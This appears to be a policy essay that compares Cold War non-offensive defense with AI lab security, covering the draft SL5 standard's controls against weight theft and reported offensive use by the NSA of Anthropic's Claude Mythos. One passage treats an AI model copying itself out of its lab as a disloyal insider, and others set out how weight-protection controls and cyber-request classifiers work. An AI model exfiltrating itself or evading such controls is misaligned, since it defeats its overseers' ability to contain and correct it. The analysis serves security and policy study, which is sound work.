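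Many in Washington were initially skeptical of Gorbachev's announcement that he would cut 500,000 troops. In the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* (1988), the policy analyst Jay Kosminsky asked whether the cuts would fall on combat soldiers or construction brigades, and whether the tanks would be destroyed or only moved further back. Brent Scowcroft, the incoming national security adviser, later dismissed the speech as "a largely rhetorical flourish", and President George H. W. Bush did not meet Gorbachev again for a year.

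The count of departing units was harder to dismiss. The National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989) reported that three of the six tank divisions had left by September 1989, with up to 2,800 tanks. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had said in January that all 5,000 tanks would be destroyed, but by May the chief of the general staff was reserving the right to keep them. The report found that the army was using many of them to replace older tanks inside the Soviet Union. The army had also kept most of the disbanded divisions' artillery in Eastern Europe and was enlarging artillery battalions there from 18 guns to 24.

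Despite all this, the analysts concluded that the withdrawal was real. They expected a smaller force "optimized for defense", which could still mount limited offensives but would need a long mobilization for deeper ones. The broken promises about scrapping tanks mattered less because tanks inside the Soviet Union could not be used in a surprise attack on West Germany.

### The treaty of 1990

New talks on conventional forces opened in March 1989, and members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990. The treaty set equal limits on the tanks, other armored vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that each alliance could have between the Atlantic and the Urals. Von Hippel puts the further reduction at 13,000 tanks for the Warsaw Pact and 4,000 for NATO.

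The treaty's categories are close to those in the scientists' letter. But its equal ceilings are a form of balance, which Neild, like most advocates of non-offensive defense, had thought negotiators had no hope of achieving. Negotiators agreed on them in less than two years, once Moscow had accepted that the side with more equipment should cut more. The treaty limited equipment but left each alliance free to choose its strategy. NATO never adopted non-offensive defense. In the late 1980s it was planning to add long-range strike aircraft and a new ballistic missile, which Soviet leaders regarded as central to an offensive strategy.

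### Did the doctrine help to end the Cold War?

In *Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista argues that networks of scientists and physicians made a real difference on the Soviet side. Many observers instead give the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War and consider the peace movement's influence negligible. On non-offensive defense, Evangelista relies mainly on Kokoshin, whom he interviewed in Moscow in 1990. In a passage that Knight quotes, he writes that Unterseher's work particularly influenced Kokoshin's views. Von Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, makes the broader claim that the Soviet scientists he worked with "had the ear" of Gorbachev.

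This is good evidence that ideas from Bonn and Copenhagen reached Kokoshin, but weak evidence that they reached Gorbachev through him. Knight found no clear evidence that Kokoshin ever briefed Gorbachev in person, and Kokoshin was not among the five advisers who met Gorbachev on October 31, 1988 to plan the speech. Western influence would also be hard to trace, because the reformers had reason to hide it. Kokoshin and Major General Valentin Larionov revived the work of Aleksandr Svechin, a Soviet general who had argued for defensive strategy in the 1920s. Knight points out that officers who had fought Germany would accept the idea more readily from Svechin than from Germans. Neild told Spencer that only someone within the Soviet system could say what effect his group had.

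The economic explanation has more direct support. The Federation of American Scientists put Soviet military spending at about 15 percent of national output, against 6 percent in the United States. In February 1989 the Director of Central Intelligence judged that Gorbachev was cutting forces mainly to move resources into the civilian economy, and that he used terms like "defensive sufficiency" mainly to gain control over the military budget. Kosminsky also thought the defense burden had become too great, but he gave some credit to American rearmament and support for anti-Soviet movements, which he said had denied Moscow the kind of easy gains it made in the 1970s. The Soviet general staff also had military reasons to rethink its use of tanks, since NATO's cheap antitank weapons had made a rapid breakthrough less likely, but it did not drop its plans to expand its tank forces until after the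 speech.

Economic strain explains why Gorbachev cut Soviet forces better than it explains which forces he cut. A government that only wanted to save money could have started with construction brigades or reduced every unit equally. Gorbachev withdrew half the Soviet tanks and a tenth of the troops in Eastern Europe, where they most alarmed NATO. He also withdrew the river-crossing units, which were probably a small part of the budget. This pattern suggests that someone in Moscow had considered what an invasion requires.

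That person need not have read Unterseher, however. NATO had complained about Soviet tanks for years. In July 1987 the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Going on the Defensive to Denuclearize Europe* urged Moscow to reduce its tank armies so that each side's defense would exceed the other's offense. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists had listed bridging equipment among the things a treaty might limit. The most suggestive clue is a shared phrase, but even that is doubtful. Grin and Unterseher called their spiderweb design "unambiguously defensive" in a 1988 magazine issue to which Kokoshin and the Soviet defense minister also contributed, and the same two words appear in the English text of Gorbachev's speech. But the February 1989 intelligence estimate has "clearly defensive" instead, so the match may only reflect a translator's word choice.

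Knight concludes that Gorbachev had already decided to make cuts and that the researchers probably helped shape the particulars. This modest conclusion fits the evidence best. The researchers explained in detail how a country could spend less on its army and still defend itself, and Gorbachev needed such an explanation for his generals. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen, whom Knight cites, wrote that even civilian experts in Moscow had been hostile to the West European debate until Gorbachev took office. The doctrine was a decade old by then, but it became useful in Moscow only when a leader had his own reasons to want it.

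### An unfinished trial

The Soviet Union restructured without waiting for NATO to do the same. Some Soviet critics thought this foolish, including Mikhail Milshtein, a retired general at Arbatov's institute, who believed that Gorbachev had given everything away and should have asked for something in return. NATO did not exploit the change militarily, but this is weak evidence that going first is safe, because the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons and began with far more tanks than NATO. A weaker state, or one without nuclear weapons, would be taking a larger risk.

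No attack ever tested the defensive army that Gorbachev described. Communist governments across Eastern Europe fell in 1989. The US National Intelligence Council's *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact* (1990) judged that Moscow could no longer rely on its allies' forces and had to doubt whether it could even bring reinforcements through their territory. The alliance dissolved in 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007 and formally withdrew in November 2023, during its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Jervis's point that leaders cannot bind their successors applies to military postures as well as promises, although a state that has to rebuild an offensive army gives its neighbors more notice than one that already has the army and changes only its intentions.

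The withdrawals also did not settle what Gorbachev wanted. Evangelista's *Economic Reform and Military Technology in Soviet Security Policy* describes a common Western suspicion that he was only seeking a "breathing space", after which a richer Soviet Union would resume the contest. A state with that plan might well have withdrawn the same tanks. Gorbachev's acceptance of the revolutions of 1989 was much stronger evidence against that suspicion, since no one planning to resume the contest would lightly give up Eastern Europe. Because the political and military changes came so close together, nobody can say how far the new posture would have reassured the West on its own. The clearest effect attributable to the posture is the extra warning time, which American analysts accepted while their government was still arguing about Gorbachev's motives.

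The West could accept the Soviet shift to a defensive posture because it could count tanks without Soviet help. The withdrawals reassured the West even though Gorbachev refused to publish his military budget, telling the Politburo that the new foreign policy would "go to hell" if the figures came out. A rival watching an AI lab has far less to count. Most of what protects model weights is out of sight, and a lab that revealed it in detail would be helping thieves. To offer comparable reassurance, a lab would need something that outsiders can check without learning how to break in.

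## What the SL5 standard asks of an AI lab

Whether a rival has reason to fear the measures that protect an AI model depends on what those measures are. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed public list. It is a draft standard for labs that want to keep out even the most capable states.

### RAND's five levels

SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the top of a scale that RAND introduced in a 2024 report on protecting model weights. The scale ranks a lab by the strongest attacker it can keep out.

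| Level | Strongest attacker the lab can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Capable states, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

The scale measures a lab against its attackers, so a lab can drop a level without changing anything if attackers get better tools. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says RAND identified 38 routes an attacker could take. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's first author, Nevo, sorts such routes into nine classes. Some are technical, such as running unauthorized code or using stolen credentials. Others involve break-ins, tampering with a supplier's products, or bribing and blackmailing staff.

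RAND outlined what each security level requires. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, is developing the top level, SL5, into a standard detailed enough for a lab to implement. Its technical group has about 100 members, including engineers from frontier labs, government security specialists and data center operators. The task force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff programs.

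Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of public knowledge. The lab has to protect its weights, research and software, the data that goes into its models and the answers that come out. It also has to keep all of these intact and available, so the standard covers sabotage as well as theft.

### Buildings, networks and chips

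The draft contains 43 controls (individual security requirements) in 10 families. Each control is based on an entry in a general catalog by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and most add what an AI lab would need beyond that entry.

The standard's chapter on buildings is based on the rules for rooms where US officials handle secret intelligence. Every computer that can reach the protected models must be in a "Red Zone", a soundproofed enclosure with unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, and shielding against radio signals. Staff enter through a chamber between two interlocking doors. Two fully vetted people must be present at all times, and nobody may bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone. The racks that process weights need further shielding that weakens escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

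The computers in the Red Zones form a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, and only machines in an enclave can use the weights directly. Every program needs testing and a cryptographic signature before it can run in an enclave, so nobody can write and run code there on the spot. Researchers and AI models that do research run their experiments on confined machines elsewhere in the network.

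Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Two devices help less if both rely on the same weak algorithm. That risk became more pressing on December 2, 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened existing cryptography, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

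The SL5 standard requires labs to hold incoming data in a separate staging area until they have screened it for material designed to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker, and they also require labs to invest in better methods.

The hardware controls mostly concern accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models. In an ordinary server, whoever controls the main processor may also be able to read the accelerator's memory. The standard requires the accelerator itself to block this access. It must also encrypt what it sends to other accelerators, run only signed code, resist physical tampering, and prove cryptographically which software it is running. Commercial chips do not yet meet all these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the main processor for part of this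 protection, and their security design does not cover physical attacks. Manufacturers have to add these features before finalizing a chip, which is one reason the task force started years ahead.

### A speed limit on the way out

The standard's most direct control against weight theft is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit works even if an attacker has defeated every other control undetected.

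Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters, the same number as Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer gives the weights away. At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes. Copying it out would take about 32 days over a link capped at one megabyte per second, and 37 minutes over an uncapped link of ten gigabits per second.

The cap does not interfere much with ordinary use, because a model's answers are tiny compared with the model. One megabyte holds roughly 170,000 English words, so many employees could read the model's replies at once. The cap interferes more with training one model across several buildings, because the machines constantly exchange updates that can be as large as the model. The standard requires staff to carry such updates between enclaves on encrypted drives, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge may make training across several sites impossible.

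Whether 32 days is long enough depends on how quickly the lab notices a theft. A thief who used the whole link would crowd out legitimate traffic, and someone would probably investigate within hours. Using only a tenth of the link would take 324 days, and by then the lab would probably have a better model. The standard lets each lab choose its own limit. The method assumes the model is much larger than anything the lab legitimately has to send out.

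A cap of this kind is about as defensive as a security measure can be. It has no effect outside the owner's premises, so it would pass Galtung's test for a defensive weapon and would not help a lab attack a rival.

### Staff and suppliers

An employee could get around a cap on the network by walking out with a drive, so the standard also requires labs to screen staff. It sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office work to the custodians who handle weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances. For the top two levels, the lab also interviews the candidate and people who know them. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff from the third level up must report foreign contacts, and custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

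Government clearances would be stricter, but they fit AI labs badly. In his talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that many technical staff are not US citizens, including some a lab could not replace, and that the clearance process is too slow for the industry. The strict separation of information that clearances normally require would also reduce productivity too much.

The standard partly makes up for weaker vetting by requiring two people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights. Suppose a lab has 50 custodians and a foreign intelligence service has recruited two of them. The chance that a randomly chosen custodian is a recruit is 1 in 25, but the chance that a randomly chosen pair are both recruits is only 1 in 1,225. The advantage shrinks if the recruits can arrange to work together, so it helps to rotate the pairs.

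Supply chain controls deal with equipment that arrives compromised. The lab keeps an inventory of its suppliers, tests samples of new accelerators, inspects important components for tampering and, where it can, buys from more than one source. It also writes security requirements into its contracts, and its suppliers have to pass them on to their subcontractors.

### How much a lab can do without the government

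Where these controls operate matters a great deal to a rival. A control that works inside the lab cannot harm anyone abroad, while help from a spy agency ties the lab to an organization that also breaks into foreign networks. The following division sorts the 43 controls by where they operate.

| Where the control works | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly inside the lab | 33 | 77% | Speed limit, sealed rooms, signed code, approval by two people |
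| Outside the lab, at suppliers that have agreed to it | 7 | 16% | Contract terms for chip makers, screening of suppliers' staff |
| Inside the lab, but possibly with government help | 3 | 7% | Staff vetting, encryption devices, protection against counterfeit parts |

None of the 43 controls involves entering anyone else's network without permission. The closest one requires the lab to collect signs of known attacks, partly from outside threat intelligence sources. Some of that information may come from spies, but the lab only receives it.

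The border between the first two groups is debatable. Eight of the 33 controls counted as inside the lab concern accelerator features that only a chip maker can supply. Moving them to the supplier group would leave 25 controls wholly inside the lab and 15 that depend on suppliers. This would make a lab look less self-sufficient but no more threatening, since adding a security feature to a chip doesn't attack anyone.

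In two of the three cases involving government, its help would only improve on something a lab can buy. The NSA certifies encryption devices to a stricter standard than the commercial one, and a Defense Department program gives access to trusted chip factories, but private companies can use these only if they work for the government. The third case, vetting, is more serious because Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private screening is enough against the attacker they describe. They suggest that labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. Not all of these require a spy agency, and Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian regulator, as a precedent for special screening rules.

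Sharing staff records with the government also creates a risk, because hackers could steal them from government networks. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) reports that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of entering sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. A government list of everyone with access to a lab's weights would help a foreign intelligence service find people to recruit.

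The count is also a limited measure of independence. It counts a set of interlocking doors the same as an entire vetting program, and the draft leaves out the many ordinary controls that a complete version would take from existing government baselines. No single control covers the certification of buildings. A lab would certify its own Red Zones, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether this means much compared with government approval.

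Nevo expects the government to do far more. The proposal includes mock attacks every quarter, led by the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command, and a dedicated effort by US intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign threats to AI systems. It also includes government-owned data centers costing tens of billions of dollars, because Nevo thinks a sufficiently secure data center is unlikely to be built without government support.

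The two documents are easier to reconcile if building the defenses and testing them are separate jobs. A rich lab could put most of the 43 controls in place by itself, and so could probably build something close to SL5. It would have trouble confirming that the controls would hold against techniques years ahead of public knowledge, because the organizations with such techniques are mostly spy agencies. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that some labs have begun to hire former intelligence staff. However, a former officer's knowledge goes out of date.

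### Where the labs stand now

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with security reviews of the companies. Both labs can therefore keep out most criminals but not skilled hackers who work for a government.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, which is a good reason to treat the exact rating with caution. But Anthropic conceded in its own August risk report that its current safeguards could not handle sophisticated insiders or state attackers who exploit unknown software flaws, and added that no other frontier developer could handle them either.

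Thiergart had given a similar estimate in May 2025, when she thought most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If both estimates are roughly right, the leading labs have made little progress in a year and a half. Nevo gives two reasons why labs might not make progress. A lab bears only part of the harm from a theft, and a lab that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no specific measures for comparable models.

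A capable state can therefore probably steal a leading American model today, if it tries hard enough. It has no right to the weights, but it may still count on being able to get them, which SL5 would prevent. The timing makes this worse, because a lab would reach SL5 at about the time a rival most wanted to see its work. Thiergart and colleagues describe SL5 as mainly for a lab that is close to automating AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

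Switching SL5 on at short notice could also cause a false alarm abroad. The SL5 network has no systems that the public can reach, so a lab that activated it could not offer the protected model to outside customers. A foreign government that saw a lab suddenly withdraw its best model and move its work into sealed rooms could reasonably conclude that a breakthrough was near. Møller feared the same kind of false alarm from tanks moving toward a border in a crisis. A lab could reduce the danger by switching SL5 on early, on a date announced in advance, so that the switch revealed nothing about its latest model. But this would slow its research for longer, which the six-month option is meant to avoid.

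Protection against sabotage can likewise both reduce and increase the danger of conflict. Thiergart expects that two countries close together in the AI race would be strongly tempted to sabotage each other as AI took over more of the research. Secure data centers would make sabotage harder, which removes a cause of crises. But they would also take away a way, short of open force, for a frightened state to slow a rival program that it believed would lead to its defeat.

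At least one benefit of SL5 extends to rivals, because China has as much reason as the United States to want an American AI model not to copy itself out of the lab. The draft treats a model that tries to do this as a kind of disloyal insider. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet written controls specifically for this threat, but they expect much of the defense against spies to work against it too.

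### Protecting ideas as well as weights

A lab that fully protects its model weights can still lose the methods it used to produce them. A separate RAND framework, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are one year behind a competitor's needs nearly three times as much computing power to match its performance, and one three years behind needs about 23 times as much.

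These insights are much harder to contain. They are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some are only a few lines long. Under the speed limit that makes a 2.8-terabyte model take a month to transfer, a page of notes would take a few thousandths of a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways that insights can leak. The experts they consulted thought that even the weakest attackers could readily exploit people and careless procedures, for instance when an employee says too much at a conference.

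The framework has its own five levels, in addition to security for the weights. The first two consist mostly of good practice that many labs may already follow. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, a program against disloyal insiders and separate networks for sensitive work. At the top two levels, staff work in isolated facilities, undergo vetting to government standards and accept limits on whom they can talk to and where they can travel. The main principle throughout is compartmentalization, meaning each person learns only what their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to hurt productivity more than weight security does, and think a lab might need government help to achieve it.

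Secrecy about ideas also has a drawback that weight security mostly avoids. Researchers elsewhere, including in rival countries, lose papers and conversations they used to have, much as foreign companies lose a service when a lab refuses to serve them. If a lab's researchers publish little and rarely travel, governments and other outsiders have less evidence for judging what the lab is building and why, and fewer people inside know enough to raise an alarm. Non-offensive defense itself reached Moscow through scientists who were free to meet their counterparts and argue, and a lab at the top security level would find it hard to send anyone to such a meeting.

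A lab does not have to protect its model weights and its research insights to the same degree. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that aims for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its insights, because it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. The same choice would suit a lab that wanted to alarm its rivals as little as possible, since it would secure the finished model while still letting researchers publish and travel. Some of the lab's methods would leak as a result. How much that matters depends on the rival's supply of chips, because a rival that steals a method, unlike one that steals a finished model, still has to do a training run to use it.

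## Claude Mythos and the limits of a purely defensive posture

None of the 43 controls in the draft SL5 standard would help a lab attack anyone, but the models those controls protect might. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. By June, the press was reporting that the NSA had begun to explore using it to break into foreign networks. Anyone abroad judging whether Anthropic's security is defensive therefore has to consider what the protected models can do.

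### What the model can do

Nearly all software contains mistakes, some of which let an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take it over. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, either to exploit them or to fix them. The most dangerous flaws are those the developers don't know about, because no fix exists yet.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

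An intruder also has to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and Mythos improved most sharply at this. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, compared it with Anthropic's previous best model on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. The older model had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

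These are a company's claims about its own product, but outside tests broadly support them. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also concluded that Mythos was a major advance in developing exploits. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, or about 20 hours of a human expert's time. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to capture the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later and also completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete.

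Nobody was defending the simulated networks, however, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target, and a rival government's most important networks are presumably well defended.

Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically to exploit software flaws. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and write that the same improvements help it both repair flaws and exploit them. This overlap between offense and defense predates AI. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists the similarity of offense and defense among many traits that scholars have ascribed to cyber conflict. An army can defend itself without bridging equipment, but a lab has no obvious way to train a model to fix software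 without also making it able to break it.

### Who was allowed to use it

Claude Mythos's ability to develop exploits was a main reason Anthropic did not release it to everyone, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The company instead started Project Glasswing, which gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. The goal was for them to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

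The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. The countries named in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, including Germany, India and Japan, are all friendly to the United States. The American government had rejected an earlier plan to admit about 70 more companies, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

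A week after the expansion, Anthropic released a successor in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. Both use the same underlying model. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen what people ask Fable 5 and pass requests about cybersecurity to a weaker model. Anthropic turns this screening off for Mythos 5. The public version is therefore safer only because of the classifiers, and a thief who copied the weights would have the model without them.

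### The NSA's use of Mythos

The NSA had access to Mythos from early on, although Anthropic had not publicly named the agency, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios also reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps defend American networks, did not have access at that point. The NSA first ran Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began exploring offensive uses, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*.

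The Financial Times made the last of these steps public in early June. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed the newspaper's account that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. According to TechSpot, they guided the NSA's use of the model and customized it for particular tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* lists China and Iran as possible targets. The newspaper's sources did not make clear whether the engineers took part in active operations or whether the NSA had used Mythos in any.

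In an August New York Times article, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), current and former officials described tests of whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks. Officials also said that the NSA was using it on an "experimental" basis, both to test the military's own defenses and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A senior official who had recently left government said that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament", which suggests that the official did not see it as a purely defensive tool.

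All of this comes from unnamed people, none of whom described a specific break-in. But two newspapers, each with its own sources, report that the NSA is at least preparing to use Mythos offensively, and a rival government would be reckless to assume otherwise.

### What the wall keeps exclusive

The security around Mythos's weights harms nobody, but it keeps other countries from having a model that can be used to attack, while the country that owns the model remains free to use it. A rival therefore has to judge the security together with the model it protects. Jervis similarly thought that forts meant one thing in a country with little else and another in a country that also had tanks.

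Møller's condition for stability, D_A > O_B and D_B > O_A, makes the problem more precise. Here A is the United States, B is China, D is a state's strength in protecting its own networks, and O is its strength in breaking into the other's. Guarding the weights helps with the first inequality, because China's offense is weaker without Mythos. It doesn't help with the second, because American offense stays as strong as it was and China cannot use the model to find and repair flaws in its own networks.

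In this example, with invented numbers, each side starts with a defense of 100 and an offense of 90. The model immediately adds 30 to its owner's offense. It adds only 10 to defense at first, because repairs take time, but 40 once defenders have finished them.

| Who has the model | A's defense against B's offense | B's defense against A's offense | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 against 90 | 100 against 90 | Neither |
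| Only A, before repairs | 110 against 90 | 100 against 120 | B |
| Only A, after repairs | 140 against 90 | 100 against 120 | B |
| Both, before repairs | 110 against 120 | 110 against 120 | Both |
| Both, after repairs | 140 against 120 | 140 against 120 | Neither |

While only A has the model, B is exposed, no matter how well A defends itself. If B steals the model early, A becomes exposed too. If B gets it late, both are safe, but only if the model eventually helps defense more than offense. Carlini and colleagues expect that it will, but warn that attackers could gain more in the short term. Lohn compared nine arguments that offense has the advantage in cyber conflict with nine for defense, and found no single answer to which side AI will help. If AI permanently favors attackers, the outcome in the last row of the table never occurs.

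### A stolen copy would arm the thief

One argument for the wall is that it prevents attacks as well as preserving the means to carry them out. A thief could pass an unscreened copy of Mythos to criminals, who clearly want such tools. According to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, Google confirmed in May the first known case of attackers using a previously unknown flaw that an AI system had found and turned into an exploit.

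This is a good reason to guard the weights, whatever the NSA does. Guarding them also benefits China, since criminals could use Mythos against Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones. But it gives the Chinese government no reason to feel safe from the NSA, so China can be right to dislike the result even if the United States is right to protect the model. In the example, B is slightly better off with a stolen copy even in the dangerous early period, because its defense rises from 100 to 110 while A's offense stays at 120.

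The exclusivity might be short-lived. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and the experts cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer estimated that China was perhaps six months or less behind. By that estimate, a Chinese lab could have matched the April model by about October. But Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 by then, so a new model can renew China's exposure even if its exposure to any one model is brief.

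### Repairs help everyone

A more reassuring reply is that the United States can share the benefits of Mythos without sharing the model. Linux, one of the systems in which Mythos found flaws, runs most of the world's servers, and anyone can install a repaired version. If shared repairs raised B's defense from 100 to 125 in the example, B would be safe against an offense of 120 even though only A had the model. The Cold War designs had no such shared benefit, since a West German minefield did not protect East Germany.

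How much Project Glasswing helps depends on how quickly developers fix the flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos, over 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, and by June the company considered the bottleneck to be verifying and fixing flaws rather than finding them. Anyone who knows about a flaw can exploit it on a user's system until that user installs the fix. Project Glasswing also does little for software that only Chinese organizations use.

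Offensive use weakens this reply further. A spy agency that wants to use a flaw to enter a foreign network has a reason not to report it, and an unreported flaw stays open in every copy of the program, including those in American hospitals and banks. The reply therefore holds for flaws that Anthropic and its partners find and report, but not for flaws the NSA finds and keeps secret, and outsiders cannot tell how many of those there are.

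### Restricted access and its exceptions

Anthropic could also correctly point out that it limited attacks by criminals and most governments by not selling Mythos to everyone. But the restrictions exempted one of the world's most capable hacking organizations. They therefore offer China little reassurance, just as a ban on tanks would if it exempted a neighbor's army.

The restrictions can also alarm countries that have no quarrel with the United States. On June 12, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off access to the models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, and the government lifted the order two weeks later. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that such episodes encourage other countries to build their own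 AI models. If so, the restrictions could produce a mild version of the spiral, even among allies.

The same order cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), although the agency may have kept earlier versions. This showed that even a spy agency can lose access to a model when the supplier withdraws it, though nobody seems to have intended the order as arms control.

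### Limits on use

In Møller's view, only whole postures are offensive or defensive, not individual weapons. By the same reasoning, it seems that no model is offensive in itself, and the right limits on its use could make the whole arrangement defensive. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much difference such limits can make, since they use the same weights but one serves the general public and the other serves professional security testers.

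Anthropic's rules already contain limits of this kind. Anthropic forbids ordinary customers to create malicious software but allows them to test systems they own or have permission to test. However, its *Usage Policy* allows contracts with certain government customers to tailor the restrictions.

Even a contract with no such exception would be difficult to enforce, because every copy of a program contains the same flaws. A spy agency could ask Mythos to examine the agency's own copy of a Microsoft product, which is legitimate defensive work, and then use the flaws it found to attack a foreign ministry that runs the same product. A classifier that saw only the request could not distinguish it from one made purely for defense. The limit therefore has to depend on who the user is and what else that user does.

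Møller's test for a posture, which is whether a state has everything it would need to carry out an offensive strategy, leads to the same conclusion. The Linux Foundation can use Mythos but has no hackers under orders to enter foreign networks. In its hands, the model is like the armored battalions of the SAS design, which were dangerous considered alone but lacked the support needed for an invasion. The NSA has the rest of what an attack requires. Møller's point is sound and would support a claim that Project Glasswing's software companies have a defensive posture, but it counts against the same claim about the United States as a whole.

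A source close to Anthropic, quoted in The Canary, offered a different justification: "The best way to build a good defence is to build a good attack." This is true of testing defenses. Senator Mark Warner said in June that, according to the NSA's director, Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later said that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of an authorized test of internal networks. Such a test requires a model that can attack, so the argument justifies letting the NSA's testers use Mythos on American systems, but it doesn't justify using it on Chinese ones.

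### Could a lab refuse?

Anthropic has refused its government before, and the outcome suggests that a lab with the best model has some bargaining power. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the defense secretary that the military could not use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and banning its products from military use. Anthropic kept its two conditions, and the NSA continued to use Mythos despite the ban because officials argued that they needed it to find and fix flaws in the Pentagon's systems.

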